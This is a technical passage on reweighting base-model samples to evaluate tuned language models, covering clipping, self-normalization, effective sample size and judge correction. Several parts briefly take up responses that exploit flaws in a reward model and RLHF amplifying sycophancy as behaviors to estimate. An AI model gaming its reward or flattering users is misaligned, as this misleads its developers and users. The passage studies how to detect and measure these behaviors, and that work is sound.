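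The clearest result comes from Qwen3-8B-Base, trained in 16-bit precision on responses that an 8-bit engine generated. P3O and GRPO reached nearly the same peak reward (0.550 and 0.542) at step 16. GRPO's reward then collapsed and was below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 through step 35. After 30 steps, the P3O model solved 52.9% of AMC mathematics contest problems, compared with 2.9% for the GRPO model and 22.8% for the base model.

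Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their GRPO baseline had no separate correction for the 8-bit engine. P3O did not prevent a collapse when they sampled at a temperature of 0.6. In that experiment the engine recorded probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, so the ratios didn't reflect the mismatch. They use e to set the size of the cap and the penalty, but they don't treat it as a guarantee that the models are close, because a batch can miss rare tokens with large ratios.

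### Soft weights from an optimization problem

VESPO keeps the whole-response weight and derives a smooth replacement for the cap. Shen and colleagues look for a distribution Q that stays close to the sampling model, favors responses that the current model finds more likely, and has a limited average weight. They minimize

KL(Q ‖ π0) − α · E_Q[log w], subject to E_Q[w] ≤ C

The KL term keeps the existing samples useful, and α sets how strongly Q leans toward the current model. The constraint is there to control variance, because E_Q[w] equals the mean squared weight when Q is the current model. Adding the constraint with a multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives

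log Q = log π0 + α log w − λw + constant

so the replacement weight is

φ(w) = w^α · exp(−λw)

VESPO's constraint introduces an exponential that smoothly reduces large weights to near zero, which makes the method closer to soft masking than to clipping. Without the constraint, λ is zero and the method is ordinary tempering.

Shen and colleagues rescale φ so that φ(1) = 1 and choose the constants by how well training works. For responses that did better than expected, they use α = 2 and λ = 3, so the replacement weight peaks at about 1.21 when w = 2/3. A response with a true weight of 8 gets a weight of about 0.00000005.

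When Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was trained with each batch of samples split into eight successive updates, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for GSPO, 57.0% for GRPO and 48.7% for CISPO. With 64 updates per batch, VESPO reached 61.8%, while GRPO and GSPO fell below 49%. On the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base, it tied with the best alternative. Shen and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores, though not obviously in VESPO's favor. In a separate test, dividing the log weight by response length made VESPO's training collapse around step 350.

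### Why success in training doesn't carry over

A training update based on a biased gradient can still raise the expected reward, as long as the step is small and points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. The gradient's size matters little because the learning rate sets the length of the step. Shen and colleagues rely on this when they rescale φ, noting that the constant only rescales the learning rate. Later updates also use newer samples and can undo earlier errors.

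*Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019), which uses a different kind of model, lowers the cap on the weights until none exceeds 10% of the total. It similarly argues that the update should still have the desired effect of raising the model's probability of the heavily weighted samples.

Clipping can bias the failure rate estimated in an evaluation, and no later step corrects the error. If clipping removes 62% of the probability evenly across failures and successes, a true failure rate of 10% is estimated as 3.8%. The same reduction would shrink a gradient without changing its direction.

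The contrast is sharpest for *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a training method that treats good and bad responses differently. As Shen and colleagues describe it, good responses get a weight of 1 and bad ones get their true weight capped at 1. The method improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, although VESPO did much better in Shen and colleagues' comparison. If these weights were used for evaluation, the estimated failure rate could never rise above the base model's, because no failure can have a weight above 1. In the three-response example, the estimate would be 1%, the same as the base model's rate, when the true rate is 40%.

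Fakoor and colleagues and Shen and colleagues provide good evidence that clipped or softened weights can train a better model, but they didn't test whether such weights can be used to evaluate one. Both groups evaluated their finished models by sampling new responses directly from them. Fakoor and colleagues drew 16 responses per problem, and Shen and colleagues drew up to 32. Neither group compared the resulting scores with a clipped average of old responses.

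### When clipping helps an evaluation

Clipping works best when the heaviest responses contribute little to the average. In the earlier example, one new response has a weight of 100,000. With a thousand base-model responses and a cap of √n, clipping loses 0.1% of the probability and cuts the root-mean-square error of the mean weight from 0.32 to 0.001. That loss is well worth accepting when estimating an average quality score, but it defeats a search for new failures if the new response is the failure.

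Clipping also works well when the tuning is mild. For a Gaussian tilt with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, capping the weights at 10 loses only 1% of the probability. The ESS fraction rises just slightly, from 37% to 41%, but the cap also protects against an occasional extreme weight.

Even heavy clipping changes some averages only slightly. In the best-of-64 table, clipping at 8 moves the average reward percentile only from 98.5 to 97.4, because the clipped responses still have the highest weights and self-normalization restores the total. The error is much larger for behavior concentrated in the tail. Suppose a response exploits a flaw in the reward model exactly when its reward is in the top 1% for the base model. Best-of-64 produces such responses 47% of the time, but the clipped estimate is 21% with self-normalization and 8% without it.

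Clipping is most defensible as a way to get a lower limit. For a failure rate, the estimate that divides by n is too low on average, and no single response can add more than c/n to it, so standard confidence bounds apply without any assumption about the tail. With a thousand responses and a cap of 10, the three-response example gives an average estimate of 10% with a standard error of 3 points, which is enough to show that the failure rate has risen above the base model's 1%. Before sampling error, adding the lost mass of 30 points gives an upper limit of 40%, which equals the true rate in this example.

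## Self-normalizing the weights

Clipping shrinks the largest weights. Self-normalization keeps all the weights in proportion and changes the divisor, from the number of responses to the sum of the weights:

V̂ = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Since the weights average one, their sum should be close to n. If a sample's total weight is too high or too low, dividing by the actual sum corrects part of the error.

### Bias and variance

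Write X̄ for the average of wᵢfᵢ, which is the plain estimate, and W̄ for the average weight. The self-normalized estimate is X̄/W̄, and its error is exactly

V̂ − V = L / W̄, where L = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − V)

L averages zero. In a large sample W̄ is close to 1, so the variance is approximately that of L, as in Kong's derivation:

variance ≈ E₀[w²(f − V)²] / n

The bias comes from the denominator. Near W̄ = 1, 1/W̄ is approximately 1 − (W̄ − 1), so the average of L/W̄ is approximately minus the covariance of L and W̄:

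bias ≈ −E₀[w²(f − V)] / n = −Cov_π(w, f) / n

If the heavily weighted responses have above-average labels, the estimate is too low. The bias shrinks like 1/n and the standard error like 1/√n, so in large samples the bias hardly matters. Like most of the literature, *Looking elsewhere* (2025), on simulations in quantum physics, uses this kind of approximation for the variance.

In the three-response example, the self-normalized estimate from a thousand base-model responses has a bias of −0.9 percentage points and a standard error of 7.7 points, compared with 12.6 points for the plain estimate. With twenty responses, the approximation is no longer accurate. It gives a bias of −46 points, which would make the average estimate negative. The actual bias is −26 points, because the estimate is zero whenever C is missing and about 78% when C appears once. Self-normalizing reduces the root-mean-square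 error from 89 points to 40, which is no better than always reporting zero failures.

Sanz-Alonso cites a proof by Agapiou and colleagues that a sample size larger than the chi-square divergence is enough for self-normalized averages of bounded labels. The chi-square divergence in this example is 16, so the sample size has to be many times larger than that.

Self-normalization can reduce variance by much more than it increases squared bias. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tests self-normalization on systems that rank items for users. With 14 items per ranking, it cut the variance of one estimator from 313.7 to 6.5 and raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0.

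### The label of the missing probability

Rearranging the definition shows what self-normalization assumes:

V̂ = X̄ + V̂ · (1 − W̄)

The quantity 1 − W̄ is the share of the tuned model's probability that is missing from the sample, and a negative value means the sample has an excess. The plain estimate treats the missing probability as if its label were zero, while self-normalization assigns it the sample's weighted average label.

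A third option is to choose a fixed label b for the missing probability, which gives X̄ + b(1 − W̄). Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that self-normalization is equivalent in large samples to setting b = V, and that the best choice is

b = Cov₀(w, wf) / Var₀(w)

In large samples, this choice is never worse, and it is better unless the best b equals V. In the three-response example, the best b is 0.97 because nearly all the missing probability belongs to a failure. With a thousand responses, using this b lowers the standard error from 7.7 points to 2.7.

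But the developer has to estimate b. A sample without C contains no failures, so the estimates of b and the failure rate are both zero. Jeunen and Gupta regard self-normalization as a stable default for very small samples. Their improvement requires that the sample include the heavy responses and that the weights be exact, with a known mean of one.

### What self-normalization guarantees

A self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of the observed labels, so it always lies between the lowest and highest label. Adding a constant to every label adds the same constant to the estimate, whereas the plain estimate changes by that constant times W̄. Multiplying every weight by a constant doesn't change the self-normalized estimate, so the developer only needs to know the weights up to a constant factor.

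In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), Swaminathan and Joachims showed why the first two properties matter when a learner uses the logs of an old system to search for a better one. Suppose the learner picks the candidate with the lowest estimated loss. If all losses are positive, it can lower the estimate by reducing the sum of the weights, and a candidate that gives no probability to any logged action has an estimated loss of zero, however bad it is. If all losses are negative, it can lower the estimate by increasing the sum, so it favors candidates that put as much probability as possible on the logged actions.

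In one experiment, a system had to assign any of 22 labels to each item. With positive losses, the system trained using the plain estimate got 17.3 of the 22 wrong on average, which is worse than guessing. Its average weight on the logged data was 0.000. Shifting the losses below zero reduced the errors to 2.15. With self-normalization, the errors were 2.08 and 2.07, so the shift made almost no difference.

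The same problem would affect a developer who uses one archive to choose among many tuned checkpoints. Self-normalization solves only part of it, since a checkpoint can still score well if its weight is concentrated on one good response. Swaminathan and Joachims also penalized candidates with high estimated variance, and without that penalty the errors in the same experiment rose from 2.07 to 3.61.

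### Five responses, one of which matters

Suppose an archive has five responses, and an outcome of 1 means failure.

| Log weight | Weight | Share of total weight | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.7% | 0 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.03% | 1 |
| 6 | 403.43 | 98.7% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.4% | 0 |

The plain estimate of the failure rate is 403.56/5, or about 81, which is obviously wrong because a rate can't exceed 1. The self-normalized estimate is 403.56/408.93, or 0.987, which is a possible failure rate. But the ESS is 1.03, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the label of the fourth response. If a person had labeled that response 0, the estimate would be 0.0003.

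The usual standard error compounds the problem because it is misleadingly small. The formula from the discussion of ESS gives 0.015, so a developer might report a failure rate of 98.7% plus or minus 1.5 points. One sample has almost all the weight, so the estimate nearly equals that sample's label, and the formula finds almost no deviation between them.

Self-normalization removes the two most obvious signs of collapse. The estimate can no longer fall outside the possible range, and the normalized weights always average one. The developer therefore has to check the average of the original weights before normalizing, as Swaminathan and Joachims do. Here that average is 82. Because the expected value is one, an average of 82 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 82, so the developer should suspect faulty probabilities before accepting the result as bad luck.

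Self-normalized estimates are more trustworthy when the weights cover only a few possible choices. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) left the language model unchanged and compared rules for choosing among eight combinations of tool and response style. The weights covered only this choice, not the whole response, and at most 0.29% of them reached a cap of 50. However, the pilot had only seven users, and the probabilities in the denominator were estimates.

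### Normalizing over all prompts or within each prompt

An archive usually covers many prompts. The developer can divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, or normalize within each prompt and then average the results.

Pooling the weights across prompts lets one prompt that happened to draw a high-weight response dominate the estimate. Suppose the five responses above all answer one prompt, and 99 other prompts each have five responses with a total weight of 5 and no failures. The first prompt then has 45% of the total weight, and the pooled failure rate is 45%. Normalizing within each prompt limits the first prompt to its proper share of 1%, which lowers the estimated failure rate to about 1%.

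The lower number isn't necessarily closer to the truth. With k responses per prompt, the bias within each prompt is about −Cov_π(w, f)/k, and averaging over more prompts reduces the noise but not this bias. Suppose every prompt has the same three possible responses as in the earlier example, and the archive has ten responses to each prompt. The true rate is 40%, but normalizing within prompts gives an average estimate of 8.5%, whether there are a hundred prompts or a million. The pooled estimate averages about 39% with a hundred prompts and approaches 40% as the number of prompts grows. With one response per prompt, normalizing within prompts makes every weight 1, so the result is the base model's failure rate.

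Normalizing the weights within a prompt is in effect the same as drawing k base-model responses and keeping one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With ten responses, this procedure can't represent a model more than log 10, or 2.3 nats, away from the base model.

Pooling is therefore the better default when the weights are exact, provided the developer checks how much of the total weight comes from the heaviest prompts. If the weights are known only up to a factor that differs between prompts, pooling isn't valid, because the unknown factors would arbitrarily make some prompts count more than others.

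### Forecasting stronger optimization

Forecasting the effect of KL-penalized training is a case where the factor does differ between prompts. The ideal tuned model has weights exp(r/β)/Z, and Z depends on the prompt. Normalizing within the prompt cancels it:

V̂(β) = Σ fᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ exp(rᵢ/β)

The developer needs only a reward and a label for each base-model response, and doesn't have to compute token probabilities or train the tuned model. By varying β, the developer can predict how the failure rate would change as optimization gets stronger.

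Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the exact version of this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For any behavior f, the average changes from its base-model value by Cov₀(f, exp(r/β))/Z. With weak optimization, this is approximately Cov₀(f, r)/β, so a behavior becomes more common if the responses that show it have higher rewards on average. Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the change, because a few responses with very high rewards dominate the covariance.

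Suppose 10% of base-model responses to a prompt are failures. One in ten of these failures, or 1% of all responses, has a reward of 4, and the other failures have a reward of −1. All other responses have a reward of 0. As β decreases, the failure rate first falls slightly, to 9.8% at β = 4, then rises to 39% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the high-reward failures. If it does, the forecast at β = 1 is about 3.5% instead of 39%, and the ESS is 96, which makes the forecast look reliable.

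If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, we can calculate where the forecast fails. With 1,000 responses to a prompt, the true ESS drops to 10 at β = 0.47σ, where training raises the average reward by 2.1 standard deviations. Below β = 0.27σ, 1,000 responses are fewer than exp(KL), the sample-size threshold that Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove for estimates of Z under exponential weighting.

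As β falls further, the forecast levels off at the label of the highest-reward response in the sample. The developer may mistake this for evidence that more optimization would have no effect.

Pass-or-fail rewards are easier to handle, because the ideal model approaches the base model conditioned on passing as β shrinks. Twenty sampled passes are enough for a rough forecast at any β. If none of the samples pass, the forecast is no change from training. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) also uses base-model responses this way to estimate β · log Z, the best achievable value of the training objective. The estimate is zero for a prompt with no passes.

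Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, call base-model sampling "statistically degenerate" on difficult reasoning problems for this reason. They estimate log Z from eight responses by a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, and correct for the change of sampler. On average, the estimate is too low by about the relative variance of the weights divided by twice the number of responses. This is another bias within each prompt, so adding more prompts can't remove it. When they sampled from a 4-billion-parameter model instead, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training fell from 65.5% to 37.1%. Their coding results also collapsed when they lowered β from 0.067 to 0.05, which they attribute to a few heavily weighted samples.

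### Best-of-n from a larger pool

Best-of-n selection allows a forecast without normalization bias. OpenAI describes an estimator that uses a pool of N labeled base-model responses, with N larger than n. It considers every possible subset of n responses and averages the labels of the winners. Rank the responses by reward from worst (1) to best (N). The response with rank i wins in a fraction

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

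of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. These fractions are the weights, and they add up to one without any division by an estimated total. If there are no ties, the estimate is unbiased for each prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes its error. The same labels also work for every n up to N.

The best response in a pool of N has a weight of n/N under best-of-n. With a pool of 1,000, that is 10% for best-of-100 and 100% for best-of-1,000. For larger n, the pool has no subsets of n responses to average over, so the formula is undefined. The exponential formula still gives a number for any β, however small.

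Best-of-n sampling from this pool can reach a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats, compared with about 10 nats for OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs. Extrapolating the best-of-n curve to 10 nats would be risky, since Gao and colleagues found that true reward follows a different functional form under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

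## Why a high effective sample size can accompany a wrong estimate

A low ESS is good evidence that reweighting has failed, but a high ESS is much weaker evidence that it has worked. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) makes the same distinction. Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that people overinterpret ESS when they treat it as evidence that an off-policy estimate is reliable. ESS can be misleadingly high because the sample happens to miss all the responses with large weights, or because someone evened out the weights before computing it.

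### A behavior missing from the sample

Suppose the base model shows some harmful behavior once in 100,000 responses, the tuned model shows it once in 100, and all other responses stay in proportion. A response with the behavior has a weight of 1,000, and every other response has a weight of 0.99. Then

E₀[w²] = 0.00001 × 1,000² + 0.99999 × 0.99² ≈ 10.98

and the ESS fraction is about 9%.

A developer with 10,000 base-model responses has a 90% chance of seeing no example of the behavior. Every weight in the sample is then the same, so the computed ESS is 100% and the estimated rate is zero. About 9% of the time, the behavior appears once, the computed ESS drops to 1.2%, and the self-normalized estimate rises to 9.2%. A sample of this size will almost never give an ESS near 9% or a rate near 1%.

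Even the true ESS fraction of 9% is too high, because the standard formula doesn't account for the outcome being measured. For the rate of this behavior, the ESS fraction is 0.1%, so 10,000 base-model responses give an estimate about as precise as ten responses from the tuned model would. Ten tuned-model responses would have a 90% chance of not showing a behavior that has a rate of 1%.

For rarer behaviors, the standard ESS can be high even when it is computed exactly. If tuning raises a behavior's rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, the true ESS fraction is 99%. But a sample of 10,000 base-model responses has a 99% chance of missing the behavior, compared with 37% for the same number of tuned-model responses.

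The missing responses in the first example matter much less for an average quality score. They make up 1% of the tuned model's output, so they can move the score by at most one point on a 100-point scale.

The average weight is a weak warning sign. It is 0.99 in the samples that miss the behavior, when it should be 1. The gap is easy to see in this artificial example because all the other weights are identical. If they varied as much as they do for a Gaussian tilt with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the average would have a standard error of 0.013, and a gap of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from noise. Weights computed on the tuned model's own responses are more informative. Among 1,000 of these responses, about ten would have a weight of 1,000, and the developer could notice them without any labels.

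*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) measures the same failure in neural samplers, networks trained to draw from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. The test target had eight well-separated clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that matched one cluster exactly and omitted the other seven had an ESS fraction between 0.979 and 0.996, even though it missed 87% of the target's probability. Samplers trained in the usual way reached two of the eight clusters and had ESS fractions of 0.907 to 0.965, while missing 78% to 87% of the probability.

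In these cases the ESS is high because the sampler fits part of the target well. A worse sampler that scattered its samples between the clusters would have a lower ESS. If the target had no unknown constant, as with language models, the average weight for the one-cluster sampler would have been 0.13 instead of 1, which would have made the problem obvious.

### A benchmark in which smoothing raised the ESS

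Landesberg and Narayan provide the best-documented case of a high ESS with bad estimates from language models. They took 5,000 English opening prompts from Chatbot Arena and dropped 39 for which the scoring service failed to return usable probabilities. Five configurations answered the remaining 4,961:

- the base configuration, Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt
- a clone of it with a different random seed
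- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt about choosing among parallel universes the response that most improves the user's life
- Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt telling it to confuse and mislead the user

None of these is a fine-tuned version of the base configuration, so the benchmark tests reweighting across changes of prompt and model size. The task was to estimate each configuration's average quality and rank the five. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg and Narayan rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1 and treated them as the truth. GPT-4.1-nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, served as the routine judge. The estimators received all of the judge's scores and between 5% and 100% of GPT-5's.

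The experiment compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, varying the number of prompts, the share of responses labeled by GPT-5 and the random seed. The direct estimators use the judge to score new responses from each configuration. All but one of them first calibrate the judge by learning from the labeled responses which GPT-5 score to expect for each judge score. The weighting estimators use only the base configuration's responses. The doubly robust estimators score new responses as well and use the weights to correct the judge's errors. The 13 estimators consist of seven methods, plus versions of six of them that account for response length.

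| Method | Pairs in the right order | With response length | Root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | – | 0.083 |
| Direct, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.022 |
| Self-normalized raw weights | 38.3% | 37.4% | 0.160 |
| Smoothed weights | 47.1% | 46.5% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 79.1% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 90.9% | 94.1% | 0.022 |
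| Combination of doubly robust estimators | 91.9% | 92.1% | 0.022 |

The errors in the last column are for the versions without response length, and they leave out the unhelpful configuration.

The raw weights had collapsed, with an ESS fraction of 0.4% to 0.7% for the three configurations that differed from the base in more than the seed. Even these figures understate the collapse, because they average over experimental conditions. On the full set of prompts, smoothing raised the ESS of the parallel-universes configuration more than 3,000-fold. An ESS fraction can't exceed 100%, so the raw ESS must have been below 1.7 responses out of 4,961.

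After smoothing, the ESS fractions were 82% to 95% for these three configurations and 99% for the clone. The tail index also looked excellent. Yet the smoothed weights ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Landesberg and Narayan had expected smoothing to fix the estimates, and they call this result their main surprise.

### What smoothing does to the weights

The smoothing procedure sorts the base responses by judge score and fits two curves to their weights, one that can only rise with the score and one that can only fall. Each curve replaces individual weights with averages over responses that have similar scores. A third option sets every weight to 1. The procedure then picks the mixture of the three that gives the weighted scores the lowest variance, and rescales the resulting weights so that they average 1.

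If the judge score captures everything about a response that affects its label, replacing each weight with the true average weight at that score leaves the expected estimate unchanged and reduces its variance. But the procedure has to estimate those averages from the raw weights, which a handful of responses dominated. Its last step also favors low variance without checking whether the weighted sample resembles the target configuration.

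An optional further step limits the variance of the smoothed weights, by default to 1. For weights that average 1, a variance of at most 1 means an ESS fraction of at least 50%, however different the models are. With the default limit, the smoothed weights therefore always meet the 30% minimum ESS fraction that Landesberg and Narayan suggest.

Nearly uniform weights also restrict the answer. Let e be the ESS fraction, f̄ the plain average of the labels in the base sample and s their standard deviation. The weighted average differs from f̄ by the covariance of the normalized weights and the labels, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

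|V̂ − f̄| ≤ s · √(1/e − 1)

At an ESS of 100%, the estimate equals the base sample's average, which is why the estimated rate was zero in the first example. At 95%, the estimate can differ from that average by at most 0.23 standard deviations of the labels.

This inequality shows that the smoothed estimate for the unhelpful configuration had to be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan put that configuration's average score at about 0.48 and the others' at about 0.75, a difference of 0.27. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with an ESS fraction of 84.6%, the smoothed estimate could differ from the base average by at most 0.21, or by at most 0.09 with a realistic standard deviation of 0.2. Correct weights would be much less even, because they would have to favor the few bad responses in the base sample.

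The other results also suggest that smoothing mostly returned the base configuration's own average. Five configurations make ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful configuration. An estimator that ranked that configuration last and guessed on the other six pairs would score 70%, far above the observed 47%. The smoothed weights picked the best configuration 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random.

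The small error of 0.025 also fits this explanation. It excludes the unhelpful configuration, so it covers only configurations whose averages are close to the base model's, and reporting the base average for each of them would also have given a small error. The reported standard errors were about four times as large as the actual errors, so the confidence intervals were wide enough to show that the estimates couldn't separate similar configurations.

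Smoothing helped the doubly robust estimators for the same reason. With uniform weights, their correction equals the judge's average error on the base responses, which calibration has already brought close to zero. The doubly robust estimate is then essentially the direct estimate, and the two methods had almost identical errors and rankings.

### The coverage explanation

Landesberg and Narayan instead argue that the base configuration rarely produces the responses that the other configurations typically give, and that this limits precision even when the weights are perfectly uniform. They support this with a lower bound on the standard error.

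Take any set R of responses. Let α be the tuned model's probability of producing a response in R and β the base model's. The bound allows for noisy labels, so the same response can get a different label Y on another occasion. Let σ² be the smallest label variance for any response in R. The variance of wY is at least the part that comes from label noise:

Var₀(wY) ≥ E₀[w² · Var(Y | x, y)] ≥ σ² · E₀[w² · 1_R]

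where 1_R is 1 for responses in R and 0 otherwise. Inside R, the weight is α/β times the ratio of the two models' probabilities given that the response is in R. The mean square of that second ratio is 1 + χ²_R, where χ²_R is the chi-square divergence between the models within R. So

E₀[w² · 1_R] = β · (α/β)² · (1 + χ²_R) = (α²/β) · (1 + χ²_R)

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²_R)

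The factor α/√β is the penalty for poor coverage, and √(1 + χ²_R) is the penalty for uneven weights inside R.

They choose R using surprisal, which is minus the log probability that the tuned model gives a response, averaged over its tokens. R contains every response whose surprisal is no higher than the 90th percentile for the tuned model's own responses, so α is 0.9. The share of base responses that fall in R, called target-typicality coverage (TTC), estimates β. They advise against using weights alone if TTC is below 0.7, a threshold set for detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts.

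All three configurations that differed from the base in more than the seed fell below the threshold. Landesberg and Narayan report that the bound is 24 to 61 times σ/√n. Dividing each of these factors by α/√β leaves the part that comes from uneven weights inside R.

| Configuration | TTC | Reported factor | Coverage penalty α/√β | Penalty for uneven weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
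| Parallel universes | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

Poor coverage accounts for a factor of about 2 at most. Nearly all of the inflation comes from uneven weights among responses that the base configuration produces, which is the ordinary collapse that ESS measures. The parallel-universes configuration has the largest factor despite having the best coverage of the three. Its estimated penalty of 47 is close to the maximum possible for its sample. About 2,450 base responses fall in R, and if one of them had all the weight, the estimate would be √2,450, or 49.5. The true penalty could therefore be much higher.

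Coverage alone does little to explain the 0.7 threshold either. Lowering TTC from 70% to 19% raises α/√β only from 1.1 to 2.1. No configuration had a TTC between 49% and 80%, so the benchmark can't show whether 0.7 is the right cutoff.

The bound also doesn't apply to the smoothed estimates, because its proof uses the true weights. The smoothed weights have a mean square of at most 1.22, so they add little variance. The problem with the smoothed estimates is bias, which a lower bound on the standard error doesn't measure. Even with the true weights, the bound can be far below the actual standard error. In the example of the missing behavior, the response determines the label, so σ and the bound are both zero, but the actual standard error with 10,000 responses is about three percentage points.

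### High coverage with collapsed weights

TTC can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose each response consists of 800 independent choices between two words. The base model picks the first word 57% of the time, and the tuned model picks each word half the time. Every possible response is then equally likely under the tuned model, so all responses have the same surprisal and TTC is 100%. However, the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per token, and the ESS fraction over whole responses is about one in 7.5 million.

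This is a counterexample to the proposition in Landesberg and Narayan's appendix that TTC falls exponentially with length whenever the models differ by a fixed KL divergence per token. Their proof sketch is about the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but they define TTC using only the tuned model's probabilities.

They also ran a simulation with exact weights and independent tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. As length grew from 25 to 400 tokens, TTC fell from above 80% to below 1% for the medium and large shifts, and the error of the weighted estimates rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error of direct sampling stayed near 0.01. They conclude that no estimator using only old responses can overcome the problem in long text. But the label in this simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would have given an unbiased estimate with an error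 that doesn't grow with length. The simulation is good evidence against whole-response weights but provides little evidence about other estimators.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The clone's raw ESS was only 26% because the probabilities used to compute the weights were unreliable. Its TTC was also too low, at 80% instead of 90%. An ESS of 26% corresponds to a mean squared weight of about 4, compared with at least 140 for the other three configurations. If scoring errors of the same size affected all four configurations, most of the collapse would still come from real differences between them.

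Some errors don't show up in the clone, however. All configurations generated text at a temperature of 0.7. If the scoring service reported probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, the error would cancel out for the clone but not for the other configurations. This is because the clone's two sets of probabilities come from the same model and prompt.

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't separate scoring errors from limited coverage. They argue that if scoring errors were the only problem, smoothing should have improved the rankings more. This argument isn't convincing, because smoothing can't add information that the wrong weights lack.

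Treating GPT-5's scores as the truth matters more for the direct estimators than for the weighted ones. All the estimators had the same target, and the smoothed weights fail because of arithmetic that holds for any labels. But the judge, GPT-4.1-nano, comes from the same company as GPT-5 and scored with the same instructions, so it may predict GPT-5's scores better than it would predict people's. The direct method also failed seriously on the unhelpful configuration, where the calibrated judge overestimated the average score by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan needed GPT-5 labels for that configuration's responses to detect this, and they recommend collecting 50 to 200 such labels for each new configuration.

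The evidence that smoothed weights fail in practice comes from one set of prompts and one base configuration, in the Chatbot Arena benchmark. The current description of their software library, *CJE*, says that this benchmark is "not human validation". Two other experiments tested calibration but not reweighting. The earlier one used 257 programming problems, with unit tests as the truth. The later one used physicians' grades of medical answers, and with 5% of the labels, calibrated estimates came within about two points of the full result in a single retrospective run. The developers now keep importance weighting and doubly robust estimation only in an old version of the library that they no longer update. The current version works only with new responses from each model.

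## Off-policy evaluation when the weights have collapsed

Once the weights have collapsed, the developer needs another source of information about the tuned model. The cheapest is often an automatic scorer, such as another language model that grades responses. The developer samples new responses from the tuned model, scores them automatically, and uses the old human labels only to correct the scorer's errors.

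### Correcting an automatic scorer

Let g(x, y) be the scorer's grade for a response and f(x, y) the label that a person would give. The developer has n labeled responses from the base model and N unlabeled ones from the tuned model. Averaging the scorer's grades over the N new responses is called the direct method. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the scorer's average error on the old labels:

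V̂_PPI = (1/N) Σ g(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)

The first sum runs over the tuned model's responses and the second over the base model's. The doubly robust estimator also multiplies each error by the importance weight:

V̂_DR = (1/N) Σ g(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)

PPI works even if the scorer is badly wrong, as long as its average error is the same on both models' responses. Since the weights average one, the bias of PPI is exactly −Cov₀(w, f − g), which is zero only if the scorer's errors are uncorrelated with the factor by which tuning changed each response's probability. The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the weights are exact or the scorer is right on average for every response, hence its name. Both estimators need a scorer that was not trained on the same labels, because training on them would make its measured errors too small.

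In the three-response example, suppose the scorer gives A and B a failure probability of 0 and gives C only 0.5. The direct method then estimates the tuned model's failure rate as 20%, but the true rate is 40%. PPI raises the estimate only to 20.5%, because C makes up 1% of the labeled responses. With a thousand labels, the standard error of PPI's correction is 0.16 points, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong. The doubly robust estimate is correct on average, and its standard error with a thousand labels is 6.3 points, half that of plain importance sampling. With twenty labels, the doubly robust estimate is 20% when the sample contains no C, which happens 82% of the time, and 120% in most other samples.

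PPI's assumption is doubtful for a tuned model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models as judges of harmful responses and found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on another's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves differences in response style between calibration and test data as an open problem. Tuning against a reward model could make this problem worse, because tuning favors responses the reward model overrates, and an automatic judge may overrate them too.

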